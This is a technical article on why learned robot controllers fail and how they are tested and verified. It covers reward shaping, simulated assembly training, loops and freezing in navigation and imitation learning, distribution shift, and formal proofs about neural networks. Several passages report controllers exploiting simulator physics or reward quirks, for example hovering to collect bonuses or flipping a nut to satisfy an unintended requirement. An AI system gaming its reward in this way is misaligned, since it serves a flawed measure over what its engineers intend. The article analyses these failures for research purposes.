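Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add progress rewards safely. The engineer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the socket. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation. Moving closer earns a bonus, and moving away again costs about as much. Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses add up to

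[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later potential before the final one. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the robot started, so every strategy's total shifts by the same amount and the best strategy doesn't change.

If the potential is 0.5 near the socket and zero once the attempt ends, the hovering robot earns −0.005 per step, for a discounted total of −0.5 if it hovers forever. Inserting at step 50 yields about 0.11. Without any guidance, the totals would be 0 for hovering and 0.61 for inserting. The guidance lowers both by 0.5, so inserting still beats hovering by the same margin.

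*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the zero at the end is necessary when attempts have limited length. Without it, the leftover term can reward the robot for finishing in one place rather than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse strategy rank highest in some task, unless the engineer knows more about the task.

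Their theorem identifies which strategy is best but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonuses affect several learning algorithms in the same way as changing their initial estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore influences what the robot tries first, and a poorly chosen one can mislead it. Suppose the potential rises as the plug gets closer to its seat. When the plug is stuck outside the side wall, lifting it increases the distance and immediately lowers the reward. The robot is then trapped in much the same way as the potential-field navigator inside the U-shaped wall.

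The ideal potential would be the most reward the robot can still collect from each situation. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy, but anyone who could calculate it would already have solved the task. With an imperfect potential, a humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* learned only slightly faster than it did with ordinary progress rewards. The main advantage of potential-based rewards was that the size of the bonus mattered less, so engineers have less tuning to do.

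### Twenty assembly tasks with almost no guidance

In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm without progress rewards, giving it a great deal of varied experience instead. They simulated a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with 20 assembly tasks, including pegs, gears, electrical connectors and nuts. The arm had to pick up each part and fit it to the board. It received a reward of 1 when the part was within 1 mm of its final position, which also ended the attempt. The only other term in the reward was a small penalty for large commands, fast joint motion and high torque.

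One controller learned all 20 tasks and reached 98.2% success in training. The researchers ran about 64,000 simulated robots at once, with no demonstrations and no settings adjusted for individual tasks. They also trained a separate controller for each task, and repeated both experiments with two progress rewards, one for keeping the gripper near the part and one for turning the part the right way.

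| Reward | One shared controller | 20 separate controllers, average |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| With progress rewards added | 17.8% | 78.3% |

Three of the separate controllers with the all-or-nothing reward, those for a small nut, a 4 mm peg and a small rod, succeeded in at most 0.3% of attempts, mainly because the arm couldn't reliably pick such small parts up from the table. The shared controller learned these tasks too, presumably because practice with larger parts carried over. It also needed only 410 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate controllers.

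Progress rewards helped where the reward was too rare to find. The separate controllers trained with them succeeded at least 45% of the time on every task, including the small parts. In shared training, progress rewards made results much worse, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses favored different half-finished solutions for different shapes. Hovering may have contributed. Each bonus had a weight of 0.01, so if both can reach their full value together, they add up to 0.02 per step, the same as in the hovering example. But hovering can't be the whole explanation, since the same bonuses worked fairly well in separate training. With four times as many simulated robots, shared training with progress rewards reached 77.4% success, still well below the 97.4% without them.

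The 98.2% is an average over all the starting situations, including some in which the part was already in the gripper or partly assembled. Such varied starts also help the robot, although they don't prescribe a strategy. The results are all from simulation. The researchers gave the simulated arm the speed and torque limits of a real one, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the controller can cope with camera errors, delays or inaccurate contact physics.

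Nobody specified how the arm should do these tasks, and some of its methods are surprising. It picks up an 8 mm peg by the middle, drops it and grasps it again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to go into the hole. It moves a small nut along its thread by repeatedly tapping one side. It turns a connector by pressing it against the board.

Other controllers from the project assembled several parts in one attempt and received a reward only when every part was in place. With ten parts, they succeeded 84% of the time. In one sequence, the arm moved a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod and then came back for the connector. In another, it threaded a nut with unusually small turns to avoid touching the connector next to it.

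### When is an unforeseen strategy a fault?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems and argues that the same optimization process produces both discoveries and exploits. The best-known discovery in the collection is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke a convention that Go players learn as children, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. It helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now study the idea.

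A robot's reward only approximates what its programmers want, and its simulator only approximates the real world. A strategy can look brilliant in training because it exploits an error in one of them. In Go, winning is exactly what the programmers want and the rules in training are the rules of the real game, so a surprising move that wins is an improvement.

Opening the wrong drawer is a fault in any simulator because the person asked for something else. Dropping a peg is harder to judge because the peg ends up in the hole as intended, but the method may depend on how the simulated peg lands. Yin and colleagues saw a similar strategy in some of their controllers, which dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again. This strategy worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the physical arm because it required precise timing.

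Success in simulation did not reliably predict real success in these tests. The success rate for fitting a drawer into a cabinet fell from 84% in simulation to 15% on the real robot, while the rate for inserting a peg rose from 55% to 85%. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, the camera-based nut-threading controller's success rate fell from 89% to 37.5%. The researchers found that controllers transferred better when they grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly than when they exploited the simulator's contact physics.

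They traced some of the trouble to the simulated gripper. Earlier work had given its pads a friction coefficient of 100, so a part stayed fixed in place between them even in physically implausible grips. Lowering the coefficient to 2 removed many of these grips, but training from scratch became unstable at 1.5 or below. The unrealistic friction had been making exploration easier, so removing an exploit can bring back the problem of too little exploration.

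An earlier nut-threading controller kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it over. The researchers suspected that the reward caused this, because it required a particular side of the nut to face up, although the nut fits equally well either way. After they removed that requirement and adjusted the size of the robot's movements, the new controller completed the task. The earlier controller may have learned to flip the nut to satisfy a requirement that nobody had meant to impose.

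Even a strategy that works on the real robot may be unacceptable in a particular workplace. Dropping a steel peg onto a test board is harmless, but dropping a fragile part could break it, and dropping a heavy one could injure someone's hand. The all-or-nothing reward does not distinguish between these cases. An engineer can add a penalty for dropping things, but only after anticipating the problem or seeing it happen. A safety review that assumed the robot would hold the part until it was seated would also have to start again.

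Controllers can be partly screened before they reach the real robot. Yin and colleagues found that training runs that differed only in their random seed could produce quite different strategies. They trained several controllers, added random errors to each one's actions in simulation, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. Success rates in this test matched real-world performance well. This kind of test favors strategies that tolerate small errors, but it doesn't measure whether people would accept them.

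## Can a controller that passes its tests still loop, freeze or collide?

In situations its tests didn't cover, a controller with a high success rate may still drive into an obstacle, turn back and forth endlessly, or never start moving.

### Why a robot can repeat itself forever

A network with fixed weights, no memory and no randomness must output the same action whenever it receives the same readings. Suppose a wheeled robot gets a set of readings A, for which its network outputs "turn right by 30°". After the turn it gets readings B, for which the output is "turn left by 30°". The robot is now back where it began, and if nothing around it has moved, it gets readings A again. Writing π for the controller,

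π(A) = right, π(B) = left

so the robot turns right, left, right, left until someone intervenes. Either turn may look sensible on its own. The same thing happens whenever the readings return to an earlier value after some number of steps. Here the number is 2, and for a robot that turns in a full circle, 30° at a time, it is 12.

Real sensor readings never repeat exactly, but a network often outputs the same action for a range of similar readings, so a robot can stay in a loop despite small sensor errors. A larger change in the readings may break the loop. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) show a simulated robot stuck turning right and left. When the same robot is in an almost identical spot with an obstacle 30° to its left, the obstacle changes the readings and the robot drives to its target. Someone who had watched only the successful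 run would have no reason to expect the loop.

### 780 networks with good test results

Amir and colleagues trained networks to steer a Turtlebot, a small research robot, to a target without a map. Each network takes in the direction and distance of the target and seven laser distance readings, which are spread over the 180° in front of the robot and reach up to 1 m. Its three possible outputs are to drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30° right. It has two layers of 16 units and fewer than 500 weights and biases.

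The reward at each step was three times the distance gained toward the target, minus 0.001. Reaching the target added 1 and a collision subtracted 1. With the discount of 0.99 that they used, a robot that turns on the spot forever collects

−0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.1

That is much less than it would get for reaching the target. So a looping Turtlebot, unlike the robot that hovered beside its socket to collect bonuses, isn't maximizing its reward. Training has left it with bad responses to some situations. But looping loses it only a tenth as much reward as crashing, so the reward does little to discourage looping when the way ahead looks risky.

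The researchers used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Reinforce directly adjusts the controller toward actions that led to more reward. PPO trains a controller alongside a critic and limits how far each update can change the controller. With each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five networks per seed at different points in training, 780 in total. Every network had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

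They then ran a prover on each network to find sensor readings that make it break a requirement, or to prove that there are none. Under the three collision requirements, the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to one side, and the other directions are clear. Under the other three, it must not loop on the spot when it has somewhere to go. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 networks broke each requirement.

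| Failure | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates between right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circles right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the 780 networks, 752 broke at least one collision requirement, and 778 broke at least one of the six requirements. The true circling counts may be higher, because the prover ran out of time on about 450 of the 1,560 circling checks, including more than half of those on DDQN networks.

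PPO networks had the fewest collision failures, but they were more likely than Reinforce networks to alternate forever. Reinforce networks circled right in 120 of their 125 circling failures.

Further training sometimes made a network circle forever when an earlier version never did. By comparing the five networks saved from each seed, the researchers found 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO. The success rate did not reveal this problem, since all these networks scored at least 96%.

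Both networks that passed all six checks were trained with PPO. To compare them, the researchers measured how far away an obstacle straight ahead had to be before each network would ever drive forward. The distance was about 0.42 m for one and 0.88 m for the other. If the target were half a meter in front of a wall, the more cautious robot, approaching head-on, would stop driving forward 0.38 m short of the target, so it would be useless for that job despite passing every safety check.

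Amir and colleagues also ran networks that had failed the checks on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that they behaved badly there too.

### How often would these failures happen?

The 752 networks that failed the check do not necessarily crash often. The prover checks every combination of readings within the stated limits, including any that no real room would produce. A network fails if one combination is bad, even if the robot would meet it once in a million trips. A network can therefore have a 96% success rate and still fail, because that rate describes only the situations that came up in training.

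Reinforce and PPO train controllers that choose their actions partly at random, but the researchers removed this randomness before the checks. They acknowledge that for these controllers the method can show only that a failure may occur, not how likely it is.

The counts are too low in other respects. The prover counted a failure only if the network's score for the wrong action beat the alternatives by a margin larger than three quarters of those seen in ordinary operation. For loops, the researchers divided this margin by the number of steps. A network that scored driving into a wall only slightly higher than the alternatives would pass, so the two networks that passed have no clear-cut failures of the kinds tested but may still have narrower ones. The loop checks also covered only turning on the spot, so a robot that drives around the same block of shelves forever would pass them.

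The researchers also searched for failures with a standard attack, which starts from one set of readings and repeatedly nudges it in whatever direction makes the wrong action more likely. The attack found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision failures that the prover found.

### Robots that copy standing still

Imitation learning can produce an even simpler failure, in which the robot stops and never starts again. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in a driving simulator to copy a program that drove well. The networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right at the next junction".

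A driving log might cover 30 seconds at a red light, recorded ten times a second. The car is standing still in all 300 records, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last one. A network that outputs "don't accelerate" whenever the speed is zero gets 299 of the 300 right without using the light. In use, once the car stops, the network outputs no acceleration, so the speed stays at zero and the network gives the same output again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem.

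The share of trips that failed because the car stayed stopped rose as the training set grew from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations. Most of the added driving resembled what was already in the set, so it strengthened the network's association between being stopped and staying stopped. Training the network to predict the car's speed as well, which encourages it to use visual cues such as clear road ahead, reduced these failures considerably but didn't eliminate them.

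The fault still occurs in 2026. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several current types of controller to make a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket. The operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the start of the recorded demonstrations. One of the controllers, Diffusion Policy, generates a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. With this controller, the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from the same recordings and retrained the controller, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts.

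Cowling trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the uncut recordings. It never started in 94 of 200 attempts. This type of network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

Two other controllers trained on the uncut recordings, ACT and π0.5, always started. ACT outputs 3.3 seconds of movement at a time, so most of its training examples from the starting position include the moment when the arm sets off. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA output about 1.6 seconds, which is shorter than the typical pause, so their first examples consist entirely of staying still. Output length alone doesn't explain the difference, however, because π0.5 also outputs about 1.6 seconds. The tests also took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and brighter light raised Diffusion Policy's starts from 2 to 16 out of 50. These results come from one task on one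 arm with one operator, so the percentages may not carry over to other robots, but the effect of cutting the pause is too large to dismiss.

The usual check on such a network, before anyone puts it on a robot, is its copying error on demonstrations held back from training. That check can't reveal a failure to start, because the demonstrator always started. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling reports that the Diffusion Policy networks trained on uncut recordings had the lowest held-back error of all and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. (Part of their advantage came from being scored over shorter stretches of movement.)

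### Getting a stuck robot moving

Random actions can break a right-left loop. Suppose the software replaces the Turtlebot's action on 5% of steps with one chosen at random from the three available. About 3.3% of steps will then depart from the loop, so the chance that the robot follows it for 100 steps without a break is 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 3%. But the robot will also drive forward at random on 1.7% of steps, whatever is in front of it, and its failures will be harder to reproduce.

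Randomness does not always help either. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA both start from random numbers each time they generate a movement, but they still froze at the starting position, where nearly every movement they generated amounted to staying still.

Memory does not reliably prevent loops. If a network receives its last ten readings, then after ten steps of alternating right and left turns, that whole history also repeats every two steps. The network can escape only if training has taught it to respond differently to such a history. In imitation learning, memory can also cause policies to repeat the demonstrator's previous action rather than work out the next one, as earlier research cited by Cowling found. Amir and colleagues left robots with memory, and proofs about random controllers, to future work.

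Engineers can also write a separate rule that detects a stall and moves the robot. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that demonstrations often contain brief pauses before difficult movements, and that robots trained on them tend to get stuck at the same points. In one experiment, where a real three-fingered hand had to insert a connector, a rule lifted the arm by 5 cm over half a second whenever the network's outputs stopped changing, then let the network continue. This increased the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points. The researchers considered it better than deleting pauses from the training data or letting the robot carry out longer sequences before it looks again, because those methods needed careful tuning and could make the robot less precise or slower to react.

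*STEP* (2026) describes a related stall, in which the commanded movements are too small to overcome joint friction. To overcome this, its method adds random noise when the commands stop changing. Real robots needed more noise than simulated ones.

Whether a push of this kind is safe depends on what is around the robot. Lifting a connector 5 cm above an empty bench is harmless, but lifting a hand 5 cm beneath a shelf or beside someone's face may not be. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise warns that speeding up a stopped car to overcome inertia can cause a collision if there was a good reason for the car to stay stopped.

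### When the workplace differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a controller met in training and those it meets in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks, changing one thing at a time. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of attempts under the original conditions, 92.4% with new background textures and 85.8% with different lighting. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when the external camera was moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Another model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera was moved.

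Some of the high original scores depended on memorized positions. Several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object had moved. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models still tended to reach for the soup. A factory that tested such a robot only on its usual part would not find out that the robot was ignoring the instruction.

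These models had trained on scenes almost identical to the test scenes, which encourages memorization. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) instead used simulation to test models trained on varied recordings from real robots. On two simple tasks, the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 90–100% of attempts under every lighting change and in 85% with new backgrounds. Its success rate fell to 60% when the wrist camera had shifted, and to 62.5% when objects started up to 30 cm from their usual places. Varied training data may have solved much of the lighting problem for this model, but a knock to the wrist camera could still make it fail much more often. On the full set of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 28% of the time, so its resistance to lighting changes on two simple tasks is little evidence of how it would perform on harder ones.

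Changes in lighting can still make real robots fail more often. *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports tests in which a robot arm learned three tabletop tasks under normal light and then performed them under purple and cyan light. One controller's average success fell from 64% to 26.7%, and another's from 80% to 57.3%. A new training method brought the second controller back up to 80%, so engineers can at least partly correct for this kind of change if they expect it.

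A controller's behavior can change while its average success rate stays the same. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.5 in pairs of simulated episodes that were identical except for one change. With one shift in camera angle, the success rate over 80 pairs stayed the same, but four successes became failures and four failures became successes. Which four episodes now fail may matter more than the average to someone standing next to the robot.

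The researchers could compare those pairs only because they fixed the random numbers from which the model generates its actions. When they didn't, the same model in the same starting state produced different movements. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that with GR00T N1.5, this randomness alone made average success vary by 8–10% between identical experiments, and by 2–3% even with more trials. On a real robot, the inputs also vary. When Cowling tested the same networks twice on the same ball positions, 40 of 120 attempts had a different outcome the second time.

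### Retraining can produce a different robot

The random seed used in training can also determine which faults a controller has. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving networks that differed only in their random seed. One collided with other vehicles more often, especially from behind, while the other crashed less but often stopped for no good reason and ran out of time. They report that the success rate in the hardest traffic varied by up to 42% over 12 training runs.

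Newer controllers can vary in the same way. Cowling trained four SmolVLA networks on the same 200 demonstrations. The networks started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts each, although their errors in copying held-back demonstrations differed by only about 1%. In *TAVIS* (2026), three training runs of one vision-language-action model with a fixed camera had average success rates ranging from 23.8% to 38.8%.

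Retraining doesn't always produce such large differences. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports three training runs for each of two controllers. Their success rates on LIBERO-Plus averaged 64.6% and 79.9%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points between runs. *WorldToken* (2026) describes 25 configurations, each trained twice. The two success rates typically differed by only 1.7% of their average, but in the worst case they differed by 24.8%. Retraining may therefore usually change little but occasionally change a lot. Averages over many tasks can also hide changes in individual tasks, as the camera experiment with GR00T N1.5 showed.

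Adding data doesn't reliably make the next version better either. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that for many combinations of controller and task, success didn't rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. Retraining can also remove a fault for no clear reason. Two Diffusion Policy networks that Cowling retrained on the uncut recordings started in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for their predecessors. Cowling had also turned on weight averaging during training, but two networks are too few to tell whether this caused the improvement or the new runs turned out better by chance.

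## What can be proved about a learned controller, and at what cost?

The prover found faults in nearly all the Turtlebot networks, but in 1,190 of its 4,680 checks it proved that no sensor readings could make the network break the requirement by the chosen margin. Amir and colleagues could get these proofs because a network with fixed weights is a formula. For a small network, a computer can often prove facts about a single decision without human help. Proving where a moving robot will end up is harder, because the proof also needs formulas for the robot and its surroundings.

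### A proof for a network with two units

Amir and colleagues introduce the subject with a tiny network that has two inputs, a and b. Its output is

2·max(0, 2a + 5b + 1) − max(0, −4a + b − 2)

Suppose a ranges from 0 to 1, b ranges from 0 to 4, and the output must always stay above 1.

The quickest way to try to prove this is to work out a range for each part of the formula. In the first unit, 2a + 5b + 1 lies between 1 and 23. In the second, −4a + b − 2 lies between −6 and 2, so the unit outputs between 0 and 2. The network's output is therefore at least 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. This bound is true but too low to prove the requirement, because it assumes that b is 0 in the first unit and 4 in the second.

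The second unit can only do two things: output zero or pass its input on unchanged. A prover can take these cases separately:

1. If −4a + b − 2 is zero or less, the second unit outputs 0. The network's output is then 2 × (2a + 5b + 1), which is at least 2.
2. If −4a + b − 2 is positive, b must be greater than 2. The first unit then outputs more than 11 and the second still outputs at most 2, so the network's output is more than 2 × 11 − 2 = 20.

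Every permitted input falls into one of the two cases, so the output is never below 2, which proves the requirement.

The first unit needed no such split because its input is always positive. Only undecided units, whose input can be positive or negative, need one. Two undecided units can give four combinations, and k can give 2ᵏ.

Tighter bounds make some splits unnecessary. While z stays between −6 and 2, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 6)/4. If this straight line replaces the second unit, the network's output is at least 5a + 9.75b + 1, which is never below 1. The output must be above 1 here, so this bound isn't enough, but it would have proved a limit of 0.5 without any splitting. Leading provers combine straight-line bounds with splitting.

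### From seconds to hours

Each Turtlebot network has 32 units, so a single decision can involve up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. To find a robot that circles forever, the prover has to consider 12 decisions together. That makes 384 units and up to 2³⁸⁴ combinations, a number with 116 digits. Provers don't go through them all, because bounds settle many units and a single contradiction can rule out a huge group of combinations. The running time still rises steeply:

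| Failure checked | Decisions | Units | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at an obstacle | 1 | 32 | Seconds |
| Alternates right and left | 2 | 64 | Minutes |
| Circles | 12 | 384 | A few hours |

Amir and colleagues stopped each check after 12 hours. This cut off 9.6% of all the checks, every one of them a circling check.

The researchers had also designed the robot to make proofs easier. Its laser beams are 30° apart, the same angle as its turns, so after a right turn six of the seven readings shift one place and only one is new. This leaves the prover with far fewer possibilities to check. The networks have 16 units per layer, compared with 64 in an earlier design, and three possible actions instead of five. The smaller networks performed about as well, but a harder task might not allow such a reduction.

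The gradient search missed a third of the collision failures that the prover found. It found 88% of the failures in networks trained with Reinforce but only 53% in those trained with DDQN. It started from only one set of readings per check, so it would probably have found more failures with more starting points.

Retraining a network invalidates its old proofs. If the requirements haven't changed, engineers can run the prover again, which mostly takes computer time. Repairing the proofs of seL4's hand-written code, by contrast, took people up to two years.

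Some of the best-known proofs about single decisions concern 45 small networks that researchers trained to reproduce the advice of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases) and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One requirement is that the network should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The networks remain a standard test for provers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 186 checks on them, with a total time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes per check on average.

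Such a proof shows that the advice is right in the stated situations, but not that two aircraft following a whole series of instructions will avoid a collision.

### Following a robot over time

To prove something about a whole movement, a prover can calculate the robot's reachable set, meaning every state it could possibly get into. A state is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The calculation repeats three steps:

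1. Take a set that contains every state the robot could be in now.
2. Work out a range that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the robot could be in at the next decision.

If none of these sets of possible states touches a wall, the robot can't hit one during the time covered. The sets have to be simple shapes, so they usually include some states the robot can't reach, and the prover has to follow those states too at the next step.

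Suppose a controller halves the robot's distance x from its target at every step, so that the next distance is x − 0.5x. The robot starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m away. If the prover treats the two x's as unrelated numbers, it calculates a next distance between 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 m and 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 m. The true range is 0.45 to 0.55 m. At each step the calculated range widens by 50%, while the true range halves. After ten steps, the calculated range is 11.5 m wide and the true range is 0.2 mm wide.

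Writing 0.5x instead of x − 0.5x removes the error here. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a proof requires that a quantity never be positive. One expression for the quantity gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is inconclusive. An equivalent expression gives −5 to 0, which completes the proof. With a network in the loop, no such rearrangement removes all the error, so provers use more flexible shapes or cut the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately.

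Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested the limits of this approach on a small racing car that uses a laser to steer along a corridor. The car had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, including a right-angle turn, from any starting position in a 20 cm range. The networks had two layers of either 64 or 128 units. The researchers divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, and used narrower pieces if the proof failed.

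With 21 laser readings, each piece took between 1.1 and 2.4 hours on average for the smaller networks and between 3.8 and 6.4 hours for the larger ones. A 20 cm range contains 40 pieces of 0.5 cm, so one proof could need over 250 hours of computing, although the pieces can run in parallel. With 41 readings, the prover failed on the larger network, and even on the smaller one, two pieces out of 100 were unfinished after 24 hours. It could not verify either network with 61 readings, far fewer than the 1,081 that the car's real sensor provides.

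The network accounted for about 10% of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car's movement and the laser readings. A small change in position can change which wall a beam hits, and the prover has to check each possibility.

Size wasn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. The prover failed on two of the twelve networks with 21 readings, one small and one large, but handled others of the same sizes. Ivanov and colleagues found that networks whose steering changed sharply with small changes in position needed narrower pieces or couldn't be verified at all. They had penalized large steering commands during training partly to avoid this.

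They then drove the real car in a corridor with the same dimensions, ten times with each of those twelve networks under each of two conditions. With most of the shiny surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, but with the surfaces uncovered, only 72 of 120 were. One network with a completed proof crashed in all ten uncovered runs, while one that the prover had failed to verify was safe in eight. The proof assumed that every beam measures the distance to a wall, but a shiny surface can deflect a beam so that the wall seems to be missing.

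### Proofs without a time limit

A certificate can cover all future time, whereas a reachable-set calculation covers a fixed period, such as the car's 7 seconds. A certificate is a function that gives each state a number, chosen so that checking one step is enough to prove how the system behaves in the long run. Manganaris and colleagues list several kinds, including barrier functions and Lyapunov functions.

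A prover can establish a safety property with a barrier function, which is negative wherever the robot may start and positive in every unsafe state. The prover shows that no step can take the function from negative to positive. Mitsch and colleagues' proof for ground robots uses the same idea, showing that the robot's stopping distance minus its distance to the obstacle starts and stays negative.

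A Lyapunov function proves that a robot will approach its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls fast enough at every step to guarantee the approach. For the robot that halves its distance x to the target at each step, x² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. This proof holds for unlimited time, whereas the careless interval calculation was useless after ten steps.

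For a learned controller, the hard part is finding a suitable function. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate, and a prover then has to check it over a whole region of states. These networks are small. The one in VNN-COMP's Lyapunov benchmark has 275 parameters and six inputs, and the average time limit per check is 27 seconds. Those in another benchmark, of certificates for control systems, have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Provers are getting faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the winning prover, α,β-CROWN, report that a new way of discarding parts of the problem cut the time for Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

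Harapanahalli and colleagues trained two networks together, a controller and its certificate. The certificate is a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance by which any two paths of the system draw steadily closer. At each training step, a bounding method calculates how badly this requirement could fail anywhere in a region, and training adjusts both networks to reduce that figure. The proof is complete once the figure is zero or less.

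They applied this to a model of a quadrotor drone with ten state variables, and training and proof together took under ten minutes, excluding compilation. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of cases in one step from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The guarantee applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and the certificate alone doesn't prove that it will stay there. Still, proving a result about ten variables in minutes is a big advance on the racing car proof, which took hours for each half-centimeter.

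Engineers can also build on an existing proof. Mitsch and colleagues' proof, for instance, covers any controller that makes only permitted choices. Once a prover shows that a network makes only those choices, the guarantee holds for the network too, for unlimited time. The prover has to consider only one decision, so the number of units doesn't multiply as it did for the circling Turtlebot.

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) used this approach on a cruise-control network with 256 units and over 12,000 parameters. The check took 2 minutes when they ignored rounding errors. Checking two networks of 270 units each, from a larger set that advises pilots when to climb or descend, took 16 and 19 minutes. Both networks are safe, but the full set is not.

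### What provers can handle in 2026

Two annual competitions show the current state of verification tools for neural networks. ARCH-COMP has a category for networks that control a moving system, and VNN-COMP mostly covers networks on their own.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 problems, the same 12 as the year before. Three of them give an idea of the scale:

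| Problem | State variables | Units in the controller | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 100 | 5 s |
| Steer a simple car model into a small target area | 4 | 500 | 10 s |
| Steady a cart by swinging a weight (one version) | 4 | 60 | 5 s |

The starting sets are small too. In the steering problem, the car's position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction. If the unit is meters, covering a 10 m by 10 m floor would take 40,000 such squares, before allowing for different headings and speeds.

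At this scale, some tools were up to ten times faster than the year before, according to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024). But the controllers are still tiny compared with Kernbach and colleagues' connector network, which has millions of weights.

VNN-COMP includes much larger networks, the biggest of which is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026 it ranked 13 tools on 3,618 checks, and α,β-CROWN won again. Developers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, so good provers have evidently become much easier to build.

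The controllers and certificates are among the smallest on the list, but the range of inputs a check must cover also matters. A typical check on an image classifier tests whether tiny changes to the pixels of one picture can change the answer. A check on a robot controller has to cover a wide range of positions and speeds, which leaves many more units undecided.

A prover can also be wrong. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some requirements as satisfied based on a search that its developer acknowledges isn't a proof. An engineer relying on such a tool should at least find out whether a "yes" means the tool proved the requirement or only that it found no counterexample.

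### A learned and a conventional controller on the same task

A fair comparison of cost requires the same task and the same kind of proof for both controllers. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft, meets both conditions. Its conventional controller was a table of suitable actions for every state. Software computed the table, so it isn't hand-coded, but its rules are as explicit as those of a hand-coded routine.

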